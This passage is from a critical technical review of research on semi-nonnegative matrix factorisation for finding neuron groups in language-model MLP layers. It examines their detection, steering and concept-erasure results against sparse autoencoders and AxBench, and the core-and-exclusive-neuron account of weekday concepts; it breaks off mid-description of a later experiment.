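Row $i$ of $Y$ holds the coefficients of feature $i$ for each token, so sorting the tokens by these coefficients shows the contexts where the feature is strongest. In layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, the top contexts of one feature all contain a form of "resonate", as in "a new advertising campaign that would resonate more strongly". A feature in layer 12 is strongest in passages about police who "enacted curfews", about "establishing a coherent code layout" in JavaScript, and about schools that must "implement a comprehensive framework". The subjects are unrelated, but each passage has a verb for putting something in place. In layer 23, the top contexts of a feature for historical documentation mention stone carvings, the narratives of ancient peoples and forgotten texts in archives.

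Shafran and colleagues see this as a basic advantage over SAEs, since $Y$ records which tokens contributed to a feature. That is exactly right only when features never occur together. In general, the formula for $Z$ makes each feature a weighted sum of the recorded activation vectors, and the weights can be negative. In the worked example, the true coefficients give

$$z_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(a_1 - a_2 + a_3).$$

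The second token has a coefficient of zero for the first feature, but it still helps define that feature, because subtracting $a_2$ removes the second feature's share of the third token. The list of top tokens shows where a feature is present, but leaves out tokens like the second, which help separate the feature from others.

Shafran and colleagues calculate a neuron group's direction in the residual stream, $f_i = W_V z_i$, to find out how the group affects the rest of the model. This direction is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's weight in the group. For the first feature above, $f_1 = 2v_1 + v_2 - v_4$. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the output vectors are $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$, $v_3 = (-1, 1)$ and $v_4 = (-1, 0)$. Then $f_1 = (3, 1)$ and $f_2 = v_2 + 2v_3 = (-2, 3)$. The third token contains the first feature with strength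 2 and the second with strength 1, so the layer adds $2f_1 + f_2 = (4, 5)$ to the residual stream. Adding up the four neurons' contributions separately gives the same result.

In a real model the reconstruction is only approximate, and the factorisation minimises the error in the activations $A$, not in the layer's output. The same activation error changes the residual stream more when the neuron has a longer output vector, but the factorisation gives both errors equal weight. A good reconstruction of $A$ therefore doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction of the layer's output.

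Suslik and colleagues also estimated what each group reads from the residual stream by adding up the vectors its neurons detect, with the same weights. To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, they factorised activations from 300 sentences about it and 300 neutral sentences, and selected groups whose average coefficient was more than twice as high on the concept's tokens as on neutral ones. They used a language model to check that the selected groups matched the concept, then removed each group's input and output directions from the weights of its neurons.

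Removing the groups lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept from 73% to 44% in Gemma and from 84% to 44% in Llama, averaged over 18 concepts. Guessing would score 25%. The groups evidently carried a good part of the knowledge about the concept, but removing them also damaged related knowledge, lowering accuracy on questions about similar topics from 89% to 70% in Gemma and from 92% to 75% in Llama.

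### How much do the settings matter?

Because the factorisation can have several local minima, Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to choose its starting values in Llama-3.1-8B: at random, with k-means, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA. They scored the resulting features on detection and steering. The detection score is the log-ratio of how closely a feature matches sentences about its concept to how closely it matches neutral sentences. The steering score combines the strength of the concept in the generated text with the text's fluency.

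| | Random | SVD | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average iterations to converge | 3,325 | 2,474 | 1,484 |
| Detection, layer 0 | 2.99 | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| Detection, layer 31 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Steering, layer 8 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Steering, layer 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

No method was consistently best, and the differences were small compared with the spread between features (standard deviations of about 1.5 for detection in layer 0 and 0.3 for steering in layer 23). k-means more than halved the number of iterations, although the number varied a lot between layers for all three methods.

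Shafran and colleagues conclude that SNMF is robust to the choice of starting values. Their average scores support this, but two runs could score equally well with different neuron groups. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for splitting the neurons of image models into more specific units, lists semi-NMF among the techniques that do not give similar results on repeated runs. Suslik and colleagues repeated their erasure with five random seeds on five concepts, and the remaining accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, but this also measures only performance. Checking whether a second run finds the same neurons would better test a claim that a particular set of 143 neurons represents a concept.

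The sparsity setting had a clearer effect on steering. Shafran and colleagues tried keeping 1%, 5% and 10% of each feature's weights in Llama, or about 143, 717 and 1,434 neurons. The smallest groups steered best in all five layers tested. In layer 23, for example, the score was 0.45 at 1%, 0.41 at 5% and 0.34 at 10%.

Their figures don't support their claim that 1% is also optimal for detection. The 10% setting had the highest detection score in four of the six layers, including layer 12, where it scored 1.03 compared with 0.81 for 1%. The 1% setting was best only in layers 0 and 18. These gaps are small compared with the spread between features, so the detection scores give little reason to prefer any of the three settings. Steering worked better with smaller groups and was still improving at 1%, so the best size may be smaller than any they tried.

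Raising $k$ from 100 to 400 generally improved detection, but made it worse in layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because $k$ exceeded the number of meaningful concepts the layer represented. Suslik and colleagues found a stronger effect in a related experiment. They factorised Llama's token embeddings, limiting the number of tokens per feature instead of the number of neurons, and used the features to erase eight concepts. Erasure left accuracy at 35% with 100 features, 28% with 200 and 54% with 400. Too many features can apparently split a concept into pieces that are harder to find and remove.

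### How it differs from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder can calculate coefficients for any new token. SNMF has no encoder, and $Y$ covers only the tokens in $A$. For a new activation vector $a$, one has to keep $Z$ fixed and solve

$$\min_{y \ge 0}\; \lVert a - Zy \rVert^2.$$

Parekh and colleagues do this for new images in their captioning model, with an added penalty that favours small coefficients. In their detection test, Shafran and colleagues instead measure the cosine between a feature and the new activations. The two measures can give different results. In the worked example, the second token has a coefficient of zero for the first feature, but the cosine between its activations and that feature is 0.18 because both features include the second neuron.

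The two methods also place the sparsity in different parts of the factorisation. An SAE limits the number of features active on each token, but its directions can involve every coordinate. Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons in each feature, and only the nonnegativity constraint limits how many features a token can use. Every feature therefore comes with a short list of the neurons that produce it, but a token's activations may be a sum of many small contributions, which is harder to read than a sum of three or four. Parekh and colleagues address this by also penalising the coefficients during training.

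SNMF also seems easier to fit on a small dataset. For a fair comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 features on the same MLP activations. They tried two SAE designs, three learning rates and three levels of sparsity in each of 14 layers, for a total of 252 SAEs, and saved ten versions of each. Features were active on too many tokens when sparsity was weak, and many were never active when it was strong. In Gemma this was so common that they had to drop sparsity as a criterion for choosing the best version. They think more tuning could improve these small SAEs.

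Suslik and colleagues had similar difficulties with token embeddings, where vocabulary size limits the amount of data. An SAE has to learn an encoder from this fixed set, while factorisation only needs to find coefficients for it. They scored erasure from 0 to 1, with higher scores for removing the concept and preserving everything else. SAEs they trained on the embeddings scored 0.41 in Gemma and 0.25 in Llama, while factorisation scored 0.72 and 0.79 on the same concepts. The comparison used the version with sparse coefficients, so it is better evidence for factorisation on small datasets in general than for SNMF on MLP layers.

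### Scaling to thousands of features

Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, while the SAEs that Suslik and colleagues trained had 8,192 or more. A layer of a large model probably represents far more than 500 concepts, so SNMF would need many more features to describe the whole layer. More features also require more text, since $k$ has to stay well below the number of tokens.

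The main work in each iteration is multiplying $A$ by $Z$ and $Y$, which takes computation proportional to $d_a \times n \times k$. Ten times as many features on ten times as much text therefore take about 100 times as much computation. Memory is also a problem, because the algorithm uses all of $A$ and $Y$ in every iteration. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a million tokens and 10,000 features, $A$ takes up about 57 gigabytes at four bytes per number and $Y$ another 40. Together they exceed the 80 gigabytes of memory on the larger graphics processors that Suslik and colleagues used.

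Shafran and colleagues mention online learning as one option, which would process the text in batches. The update for $Z$ suits this well because it depends on the text only through $AY^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Both are sums over tokens, so a program can add each batch's contribution and then discard the batch. The coefficients of each batch would still need their own updates.

They also suggest replacing the square-root rule with projected gradient descent, which moves each coefficient in the direction that lowers the error and sets any negative result to zero. In the worked example, half the derivative at the starting point has rows (1, 6, −6) and (5, 1, −1). Subtracting 0.2 times these values from the initial coefficients gives the rows (0.8, −0.2, 2.2) and (0, 0.8, 1.2), and the −0.2 is then set to 0. Both coefficients that should be zero get there in one step, and the error drops to 0.96,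 compared with 4.0 for the square-root rule. Later steps can raise a coefficient from zero again.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the step size, and here steps larger than about 0.3 can overshoot further each time. Shafran and colleagues tried projected gradient descent early on and found that it performed about as well as the square-root rule, which they kept because it was simple and standard. They expect projected gradient descent to be more useful in larger versions because it allows extra penalties, such as one for sparse coefficients.

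The proportion of neurons in each group would probably have to change too. With 10,000 features and 1% of neurons per feature, the average neuron would belong to 100 groups, and unrelated groups would overlap because there were so many. Barez and colleagues judge SNMF to be competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

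## Do the extracted groups detect and steer the concepts they are named after?

The label of a neuron group is a guess. Shafran and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the tokens on which a group was most active, with the surrounding words, and asked for the "single most obvious connection". The answer may fit only those tokens, so they tested each label on new text. They measured whether the group was more active in sentences about the concept, and whether amplifying the group made the model being studied write about it.

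### Detection in new sentences

From each label, a language model wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones on other topics. Shafran and colleagues ran them through the model under study, recorded the MLP activations on every token, and calculated the cosine between those activations and the feature. Each sentence counted with its highest cosine, so one matching word could be enough. If $\bar a_{\text{activating}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neutral}}$ are the averages over the two sets of five, the detection score is

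$$S_{CD} = \log\frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

Averages of 0.30 and 0.10 give a score of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and a group scores 0 if it responds equally to both kinds of sentence. The score uses the cosine instead of the dot product because the dot product also grows with the length of the activation vector, which would make scores from different methods hard to compare.

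More than 75% of the SNMF features scored above zero. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B varied a lot between layers. The last column shows each average converted back into a ratio of cosines, assuming natural logarithms.

| Layer | Average score | Standard deviation | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 1.55 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.68 | 10 |
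| 25 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 6.6 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Shafran and colleagues compared these features with features from two kinds of SAE. They randomly sampled 100 features per layer from public SAEs that other researchers had trained on MLP outputs, and they trained their own small SAEs, with 100 features each, on the same sentences as SNMF. They give layer-by-layer numbers only for SNMF and show the SAE scores only in plots. They read the plots as showing that SNMF generally matched or exceeded the public SAEs and did better than the small ones.

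They suggest that layer 0 scores so well because its activations have passed through little attention and therefore mix fewer concepts. A simpler explanation is that many layer 0 labels name a single word, which is easy to detect there because the activations still depend mostly on the current token. Labels such as 'the word "resonate" and variations' arose because the labelling prompt told GPT-4o-mini to ignore the context whenever the tokens alone showed a connection.

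A score above zero is also easy to get. A feature unrelated to its label would get one about half the time, so the 75% should be compared with 50%, not zero. The neutral sentences make the test even easier, because the prompt required a completely unrelated topic. A group that responds to both recipes and court rulings but is labelled "recipes" would pass unless one of the five neutral sentences happened to be about a court. The test can therefore show that a group responds to what its label describes, but it would miss most other things the group responds to. This matters because neuron groups are supposed to solve polysemanticity.

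Some details favour SNMF over the public SAEs in particular. The cosines are computed in different spaces. SNMF features have one coordinate for each of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, whereas the public SAE features have one for each of the 4,096 dimensions of the layer's output. Cosines between unrelated directions tend to be smaller in spaces with more dimensions. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, their typical size is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.008 for SNMF and 0.016 for the public SAEs. If real activations behaved like random vectors, the smaller denominator alone would raise the SNMF score by about 0.6. This doesn't apply to the small SAEs, which used the same neurons as SNMF. For both kinds of SAE, however, the cosine ignores the threshold that an SAE normally uses to decide whether a feature is present.

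The labelling differed too, because Neuronpedia had generated the labels for the public SAE features with its own procedure. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that SNMF may score higher because its coefficient matrix makes its features easier to label. Easier labelling would help anyone trying to interpret a layer, but it wouldn't mean that the neuron groups are cleaner than SAE features.

### Steering towards the label

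The steering test started every text with the words "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued. Features differ in length and influence, so the same multiplier could barely affect one text and ruin another. Shafran and colleagues therefore set the strength by its effect on the model's predictions, using the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

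$$D = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the normal probability of token $w$ and $q(w)$ is its probability under steering. If steering halved the probability of every token that normally has a nonzero probability, and moved the other half to tokens that normally have zero probability, $D$ would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

They tried seven target values of the divergence, each with the feature's original sign and with its sign reversed, because a feature may suppress its concept instead of promoting it. With eight texts for each combination, that made $7 \times 2 \times 8 = 112$ completions per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the texts expressed the concept and how fluent they were, and the best combination of target value and sign determined the feature's final score.

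| Llama layer | Average SNMF score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The early layers scored poorly even though their concept ratings were relatively high. A change in layer 0 passes through every later layer, and it often destroyed the fluency of the text. Text that repeats "resonate" forty times, for example, expresses the concept but doesn't show useful control of the model.

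These scores are low in absolute terms. Shafran and colleagues followed the scoring of an earlier benchmark, AxBench, as closely as they could. AxBench rates each aspect 0, 1 or 2 and combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. On that scale, a text that partially expresses the concept and has noticeable errors scores 1, and the average for the best Llama layer is below 0.5. In most layers the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average or larger, which suggests that some features steered well and many had little effect.

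### The comparison with difference-in-means

Besides the two kinds of SAE, the steering test included difference-in-means, a simple method that needs labelled examples. It takes the average activation over texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activation vectors from the two sets of texts. Any other difference between the sets also ends up in $w$. Suppose the concept contributes $(1, 0)$ to every positive example, mentions of parks contribute $(0, 1)$ to half of them, and the negative examples contribute nothing. The difference in means is then $(1, 0.5)$, and steering with it will also produce some mentions of parks. Shafran and colleagues calculated a vector for each label from 72 sentences that expressed the concept and 72 neutral ones.

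SNMF steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Its advantage over difference-in-means was less clear. SNMF outperforms that method according to the paper's abstract, but "often matches or exceeds" it according to the paper's account of the results. The researchers think difference-in-means picks up unrelated content, especially in early layers, where the tokens of a sentence have little in common and their average means little.

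The scores vary widely, so small gaps between the methods' averages may be due to chance. With 100 features per method and standard deviations around 0.32, a gap has to be at least about 0.09 to make that unlikely.

### What AxBench measured

This test was modelled on a larger one, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), whose results explain why SAEs had a poor reputation for steering. Geiger worked on both AxBench and SNMF. *AxBench* compared about a dozen methods on the same 500 concepts, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

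Wu and colleagues included hard negatives in their detection test. These are texts that use a related word in another sense, so a method could not succeed by spotting the word. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths, and a judge model rated each answer on the concept, fluency, and relevance to the instruction. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

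| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Prompting the model to include the concept worked far better than any SAE feature. Difference-in-means had the best detection score of all the methods, but its steering score was little more than a quarter of prompting's. It is therefore only a modest baseline for steering, and matching it is little evidence of how well SNMF would compare with a prompt.

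In the two SAE rows, using the training examples to choose a better feature for each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A neuron group that passes the detection test may therefore still be useless for steering, so SNMF's detection and steering results each need separate support.

The SNMF steering test departs from AxBench in several ways.

| | AxBench | SNMF steering test |
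|---|---|---|
| Concepts | The same 500 for every method | Each method's own features |
| Models | Instruction-tuned | Base models |
| Text to continue | Ten instructions per concept | "I think that" |
| Where the direction acts | Residual stream | MLP output |
| Choice of strength | Half the instructions, tested on the other half | Best result kept |
| Ratings | Concept, fluency, relevance to the instruction | Concept, fluency |
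| Prompting as a baseline | Yes | No |

Shafran and colleagues defend these changes by arguing that base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so their answers can't be judged on relevance to an instruction. They also argue that a fixed list of concepts doesn't suit methods that find their own features, because SNMF and an SAE will usually find different ones. They therefore kept AxBench's prompts and scoring where they could and applied one procedure to every method, and they call the comparison fair and symmetric. Using the same procedure removes some kinds of bias, but it can't correct for differences in its inputs.

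### Problems that affect every method

Keeping the best of 14 settings raises every method's score. Suppose a feature has no effect, and 5% of completions mention its concept by chance. With eight completions per setting, the best of the 14 settings will mention the concept in about a fifth of its completions on average, four times the true rate. The search was the same for every method, but it raises scores more for methods whose output varies more between settings.

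Other steering tests avoid this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also steers the continuation of short neutral openings, but uses 16. It chooses the steering strength for each concept on some openings and scores it on the rest, rotating until every opening has been used for scoring. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports results for each strength separately and subtracts the score of an unsteered answer to the same prompt, which removes mentions of the concept that would have occurred anyway. The published SNMF comparison includes neither an unsteered baseline nor random directions.

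A second problem is that, in later layers, the steering test measured whether a feature promoted a concept that had been inferred from the tokens it promotes. For these layers, Shafran and colleagues replaced the labels based on activating texts with labels from vocabulary projection, for which a language model described the tokens that each feature promoted and suppressed most. This choice was reasonable, because earlier work by Geva, Geiger and others had found that such labels describe features in upper layers better.

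The steering test is almost circular in the last layer because, apart from rescaling, steering there raises each token's score in proportion to the projection that determined the label. Even so, the average in layer 31 was only 0.31, lower than in layer 23, perhaps because pushing a few tokens directly makes the text repetitive. The test is more informative in middle layers, where later layers could still undo or redirect the effect.

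Their description does not make clear which concept they judged each difference-in-means vector against, so it is uncertain whether this problem affects all methods equally. If they used the concept in the vector's training sentences, the comparison would favour SNMF and the SAEs, because only those methods had labels drawn from their own promoted tokens. If they gave each vector a new label from its own promoted tokens, the test no longer measured how well difference-in-means steers towards a concept chosen in advance.

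The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another shared weakness. Shafran and colleagues had people rate 50 of the examples it had judged and found a rank correlation of 0.8 between the human and model ratings. That is good agreement, although with 50 examples the true value could plausibly be between about 0.66 and 0.89. A rank correlation also shows only that people and the judge order the texts similarly. Fifty examples spread over several methods are too few to show whether the judge's ratings favour one method.

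### Problems that favour SNMF

The biggest imbalance between SNMF and the public SAEs is in the choice of concepts. SNMF's features came from sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts. The public SAEs learned thousands of features from general text, and a random draw from them includes many that are obscure or poorly labelled. A steering score also depends on how easily a model can write about the concept after "I think that", which is easier for historical documentation than for a particular use of a closing bracket.

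The comparison doesn't entirely favour SNMF, because Shafran and colleagues scored all 100 SNMF features without discarding the bad ones, and many had nothing to do with the 20 concepts. But Neuronpedia's catalogue already had SAE features for those 20 concepts, and steering with them would have been a closer comparison. Shafran and colleagues also calculated separate sets of difference-in-means vectors for the SNMF and SAE labels. Since the method is the same, a gap between the two sets would indicate how much easier the SNMF concepts were, but they don't discuss it.

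Later work on SAEs suggests that random sampling matters a great deal. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, gave each SAE feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens a feature promotes match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The study used SAEs on the residual stream, so the result may not carry over fully to MLP outputs.

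In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted AxBench along similar lines. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for SAE features that were often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. They tested each steering strength on instructions that had not been used to choose it.

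On several forums these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as SAEs had in AxBench. Better labels explain only part of the difference, because the selected features beat random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Wu and colleagues had warned that shallow labels accounted for at least some of the SAEs' poor performance.

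Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of zero to text that was clearly on or near the topic. In a small trial, students tended to rate some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method.

Their selected features aren't directly comparable with SNMF's 100 unselected ones, because they show how well the best features of a large SAE can steer, while SNMF's average shows how well a typical feature steers. But Shafran and colleagues used random public SAE features as their baseline, which is the weakest way to use an SAE. Beating that baseline doesn't show whether SNMF is better than, equal to or worse than an SAE at steering towards a concept somebody wants.

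The small SAEs avoid the sampling problem because they learned from the same sentences as SNMF and all 100 of their features were included in the comparison. But they had little training data. SAEs usually have thousands of features and learn from enormous amounts of text, whereas these had 100 features and saw the same 200 sentences 500 times. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain the result, but the lack of text still might. They also selected the best versions by how little the reconstructions changed the model's predictions and, except in Gemma, by sparsity, neither of which guarantees good steering. The result supports SNMF as the better choice for a few hundred sentences, but doesn't show which method is better with a few million.

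### Larger tests and replications

No independent team appears to have repeated the steering comparison by early December 2026. The closest follow-up, the erasure work of Suslik and colleagues, gives separate evidence that the neuron groups have causal effects, using multiple-choice questions that can be scored without a judge model. But Shafran and Geva took part in that work, and erasing a concept is a different task from making a model write about it.

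Bağcı and colleagues ran semi-NMF on a larger scale, as one of the baselines for their method of splitting neurons. They fitted it to 400,000 tokens, a subsample chosen to fit in memory, and used eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with a penalty for using many features at once. They tuned semi-NMF and the SAEs by the same criterion, so the comparison is fairer than the one with 200 sentences. However, they compared the methods only on reconstruction and properties of individual units, and didn't steer a language model.

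*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that its method, which divides the activation space into regions, often steers better than SAEs, as has been reported for SNMF. The alternatives to SAEs have not been tested on a shared set of concepts, so these separate results don't show which is best. Barez and colleagues concluded in their November 2026 survey that SNMF had proved competitive only in small evaluations. Shafran and Geva are among the survey's authors, so the group was well placed to know of any larger ones.

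## Are specific concepts built from neurons that related concepts share?

The steering results show what whole neuron groups do, but not how the groups relate to each other. Shafran and colleagues argue that the groups for related concepts, such as Monday and Tuesday, overlap. They propose that an MLP layer represents a specific concept with core neurons, which are shared by all the related concepts, and exclusive neurons, which belong to that concept alone. Their main example is the seven days of the week, which they studied partly by applying SNMF to its own output.

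### Factorising the features again

Ordinary SNMF approximates the activations as $A \approx Z_0Y_0$. Recursive SNMF then treats the features in $Z_0$ as data and approximates them with a smaller number of features, $Z_0 \approx Z_1Y_1$. It repeats this until only a few features remain. The idea comes from *Hierarchical Data Representation Model* (Song and Lee, 2013), which stacked several layers of NMF to find hierarchies in documents and images.

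Shafran and colleagues used 400, 200, 100 and 50 features at successive levels. Substituting each level into the one before gives

$$A \approx Z_0Y_0 \approx Z_1Y_1Y_0 \approx \dots \approx Z_L Y_L \cdots Y_1 Y_0,$$

with $L = 3$ for four levels. A feature at any level is still a list of weights over the neurons. The matrix $Y_1$ has 200 rows and 400 columns, and each column contains the recipe for rebuilding one fine feature from the coarse ones. After factorising level by level, they tuned all the levels jointly with gradient descent to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - Z_L Y_L \cdots Y_1 Y_0 \rVert_F^2$.

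Suppose the Saturday feature is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the Sunday feature is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first two neurons respond to both days, and the last two to one day each. If the features merge into one coarse feature that must represent both days equally, the best choice is their average, (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The shared neurons keep their full weight, while the others lose half of theirs. If all seven days merged the same way, a neuron exclusive to one day would keep only a seventh of its weight. A winner-take-all step would then tend to remove that neuron and leave the shared ones.

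To draw the hierarchy as a tree, Shafran and colleagues linked each coarse feature to the fine features with the largest coefficients for it, and dropped links below a fixed threshold. They labelled a coarse feature by working out how strongly it is present on each token:

$$Y^{(0 \to i)} = Y_i \cdots Y_1 Y_0.$$

(Their appendix gives the product in the reverse order, but the matrix sizes only fit in this order.) Suppose a weekend feature has a coefficient of 1 for both the Saturday and the Sunday feature. On a token where the Saturday feature has strength 0.9 and the Sunday feature 0.1, the weekend feature has strength 1.0. On the token "Monday", where both are absent, its strength is 0. Its top contexts are therefore those of its children, and it gets a sensible label whenever the merged features are related.

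### The weekday tree

To build the weekday tree, Shafran and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 200 sentences about units of time, including more than ten for each day and month name. They chose this subject because earlier work had found that GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle. They then factorised the activations of GPT-2 Small on these sentences.

At the lowest level of the tree, features responded to single days. Higher up, these merged into features for the middle and the end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general. One feature responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". These three words tend to occur in similar sentences. Spelling wouldn't explain the grouping, since "weekend" doesn't end in "day".

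Shafran and colleagues also show trees from layer 0, based on a broader set of sentences. In two, narrower features merge into broader ones about dining and music. In another, the merged features have different meanings but similar grammatical roles. They hand-picked these examples from a larger pool to illustrate different kinds of merging, so the trees show that recursive SNMF can produce sensible categories, but not how often it does.

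### Counting the neurons that weekdays share

To find out which neurons the weekday features have in common, Shafran and colleagues replaced the largest weights in each feature with 1 and the rest with 0. If $\bar Z$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$M = \bar Z^\top \bar Z$$

contains the overlaps: $M_{ij}$ is the number of neurons that features $i$ and $j$ share. They compared the seven weekday features with each other and with randomly chosen features from the same factorisation.

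The features for the days of the week shared many more neurons with each other than with the random features. Saturday and Sunday overlapped more with each other than with the other five days, and Monday to Friday overlapped more among themselves than with the weekend. Some overlap is expected, since two groups of about 154 neurons chosen at random from 3,072 would share about eight, but the random features overlapped little with the days of the week. The random features also came from sentences about time, so the core neurons probably respond to days of the week in particular rather than to any mention of time.

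This count needs only one factorisation. If the features come from the first level, before the joint tuning, the recursion can't have created the overlap.

The result is less tidy than the idea of additive parts would suggest, however. With 400 features available, SNMF could have given the core neurons a feature of their own and used a separate feature for each day's exclusive neurons. Instead, every weekday feature contains its own copy of the core. Both solutions describe the activations on "Monday" equally well:

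$$a_{\text{Monday}} = (z_{\text{core}} + z_{\text{exclusive}}) \quad\text{or}\quad a_{\text{Monday}} = z_{\text{core}} + z_{\text{exclusive}}.$$

The first uses one feature with a coefficient of 1, and the second uses two features. The activations don't determine which is correct. The overlap does indicate that some neurons are active on all seven day names, but averaging each neuron's activation over the tokens for each day is a simpler way to check this and needs no factorisation.

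### Amplifying core and exclusive neurons

Neurons that fire on the same words may still have different effects on the model's predictions. Shafran and colleagues therefore amplified the core neurons and each day's exclusive neurons separately while the model processed the words "I think that". They measured the change in the seven weekday tokens' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They used GPT-2 Large, a bigger model whose neurons don't correspond to those of GPT-2 Small.

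| Day | Core neurons: effect on this day | Its exclusive neurons: effect on this day | Its exclusive neurons: effects on the other six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | 5.7 | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | 5.4 | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | 5.8 | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday | 6.0 | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | 5.4 | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday | 4.7 | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

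The core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday's by 0.7. Tuesday's neurons acted almost entirely by lowering the other days' logits. They raised Tuesday's logit by only 0.5 but lowered Monday's by 3.3, which made Tuesday about 45 times more likely relative to Monday.

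The experiment has a serious gap, because the table contains no unrelated tokens. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit would not change them. If amplifying the core neurons also raised "table" and "Paris" by 5, the column for the core neurons would look the same, but the neurons would not be specific to weekdays. The experiment also does not compare the core neurons with random sets of neurons. Amplifying any set of similar size might move the weekday logits by several points, and those logits might well move together because weekdays are used in similar ways.

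The evidence that the exclusive neurons promote their own days is stronger. Each set raised its own day more than any other, and a shift that affects all seven days equally wouldn't change which day rises most. If the exclusive neurons had no connection with their days and each day were equally likely to come top, this would happen about once in 820,000 tries. The factorisation couldn't have built in this match either, because it used only the activations, not the neurons' output vectors or the output matrix. It is less certain that the exclusive neurons suppress the other days, because they may lower unrelated tokens just as much.

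Shafran and colleagues don't report the layer, the number of neurons in each set or how strongly they amplified the neurons, so the effects may come from activations far outside the normal range. They also didn't test the middle of the hierarchy, such as a weekend group, because neurons that only Saturday and Sunday share are neither core nor exclusive.

The experiments didn't test one prediction of the claim that the model builds "Thursday" from core and exclusive neurons. Amplifying Thursday's exclusive neurons lowered Monday by 0.9. If the core and exclusive neurons' effects add up, amplifying both groups together should raise Thursday by about $5.8 + 4.5 = 10.3$ and Monday by only $5.8 - 0.9 = 4.9$. Later layers could change these numbers, but Thursday should still rise much more than Monday. Ablation would also help test the claim. If GPT-2 relies on the core neurons, removing them after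 "The day after Monday is" should make every weekday less likely, and removing Tuesday's exclusive neurons should mainly affect Tuesday.

### Do broad features cover the effects of narrow ones?

Weekdays could be a special case, since there are only seven of them and they occur in almost identical contexts. Shafran and colleagues therefore ran a broader test on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They had GPT-4o choose 50 nouns, such as "car", and looked up related concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Most of these concepts were parts or members, such as a tyre for a car. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote five sentences for each related concept, for a total of 873.

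The researchers factorised the activations into 500 fine features, then factorised those into 200 coarse features. They counted a fine feature as a coarse feature's child if it accounted for at least 2.5% of the coarse feature's coefficients. An even spread over all 500 fine features would give each one 0.2%.

For every parent with at least two children, they amplified the parent and each child separately on 20 prompts. Let $P$ be the 50 tokens whose logits rose most when they amplified the parent, and $C_j$ the ten tokens that rose most for child $j$. They calculated two scores:

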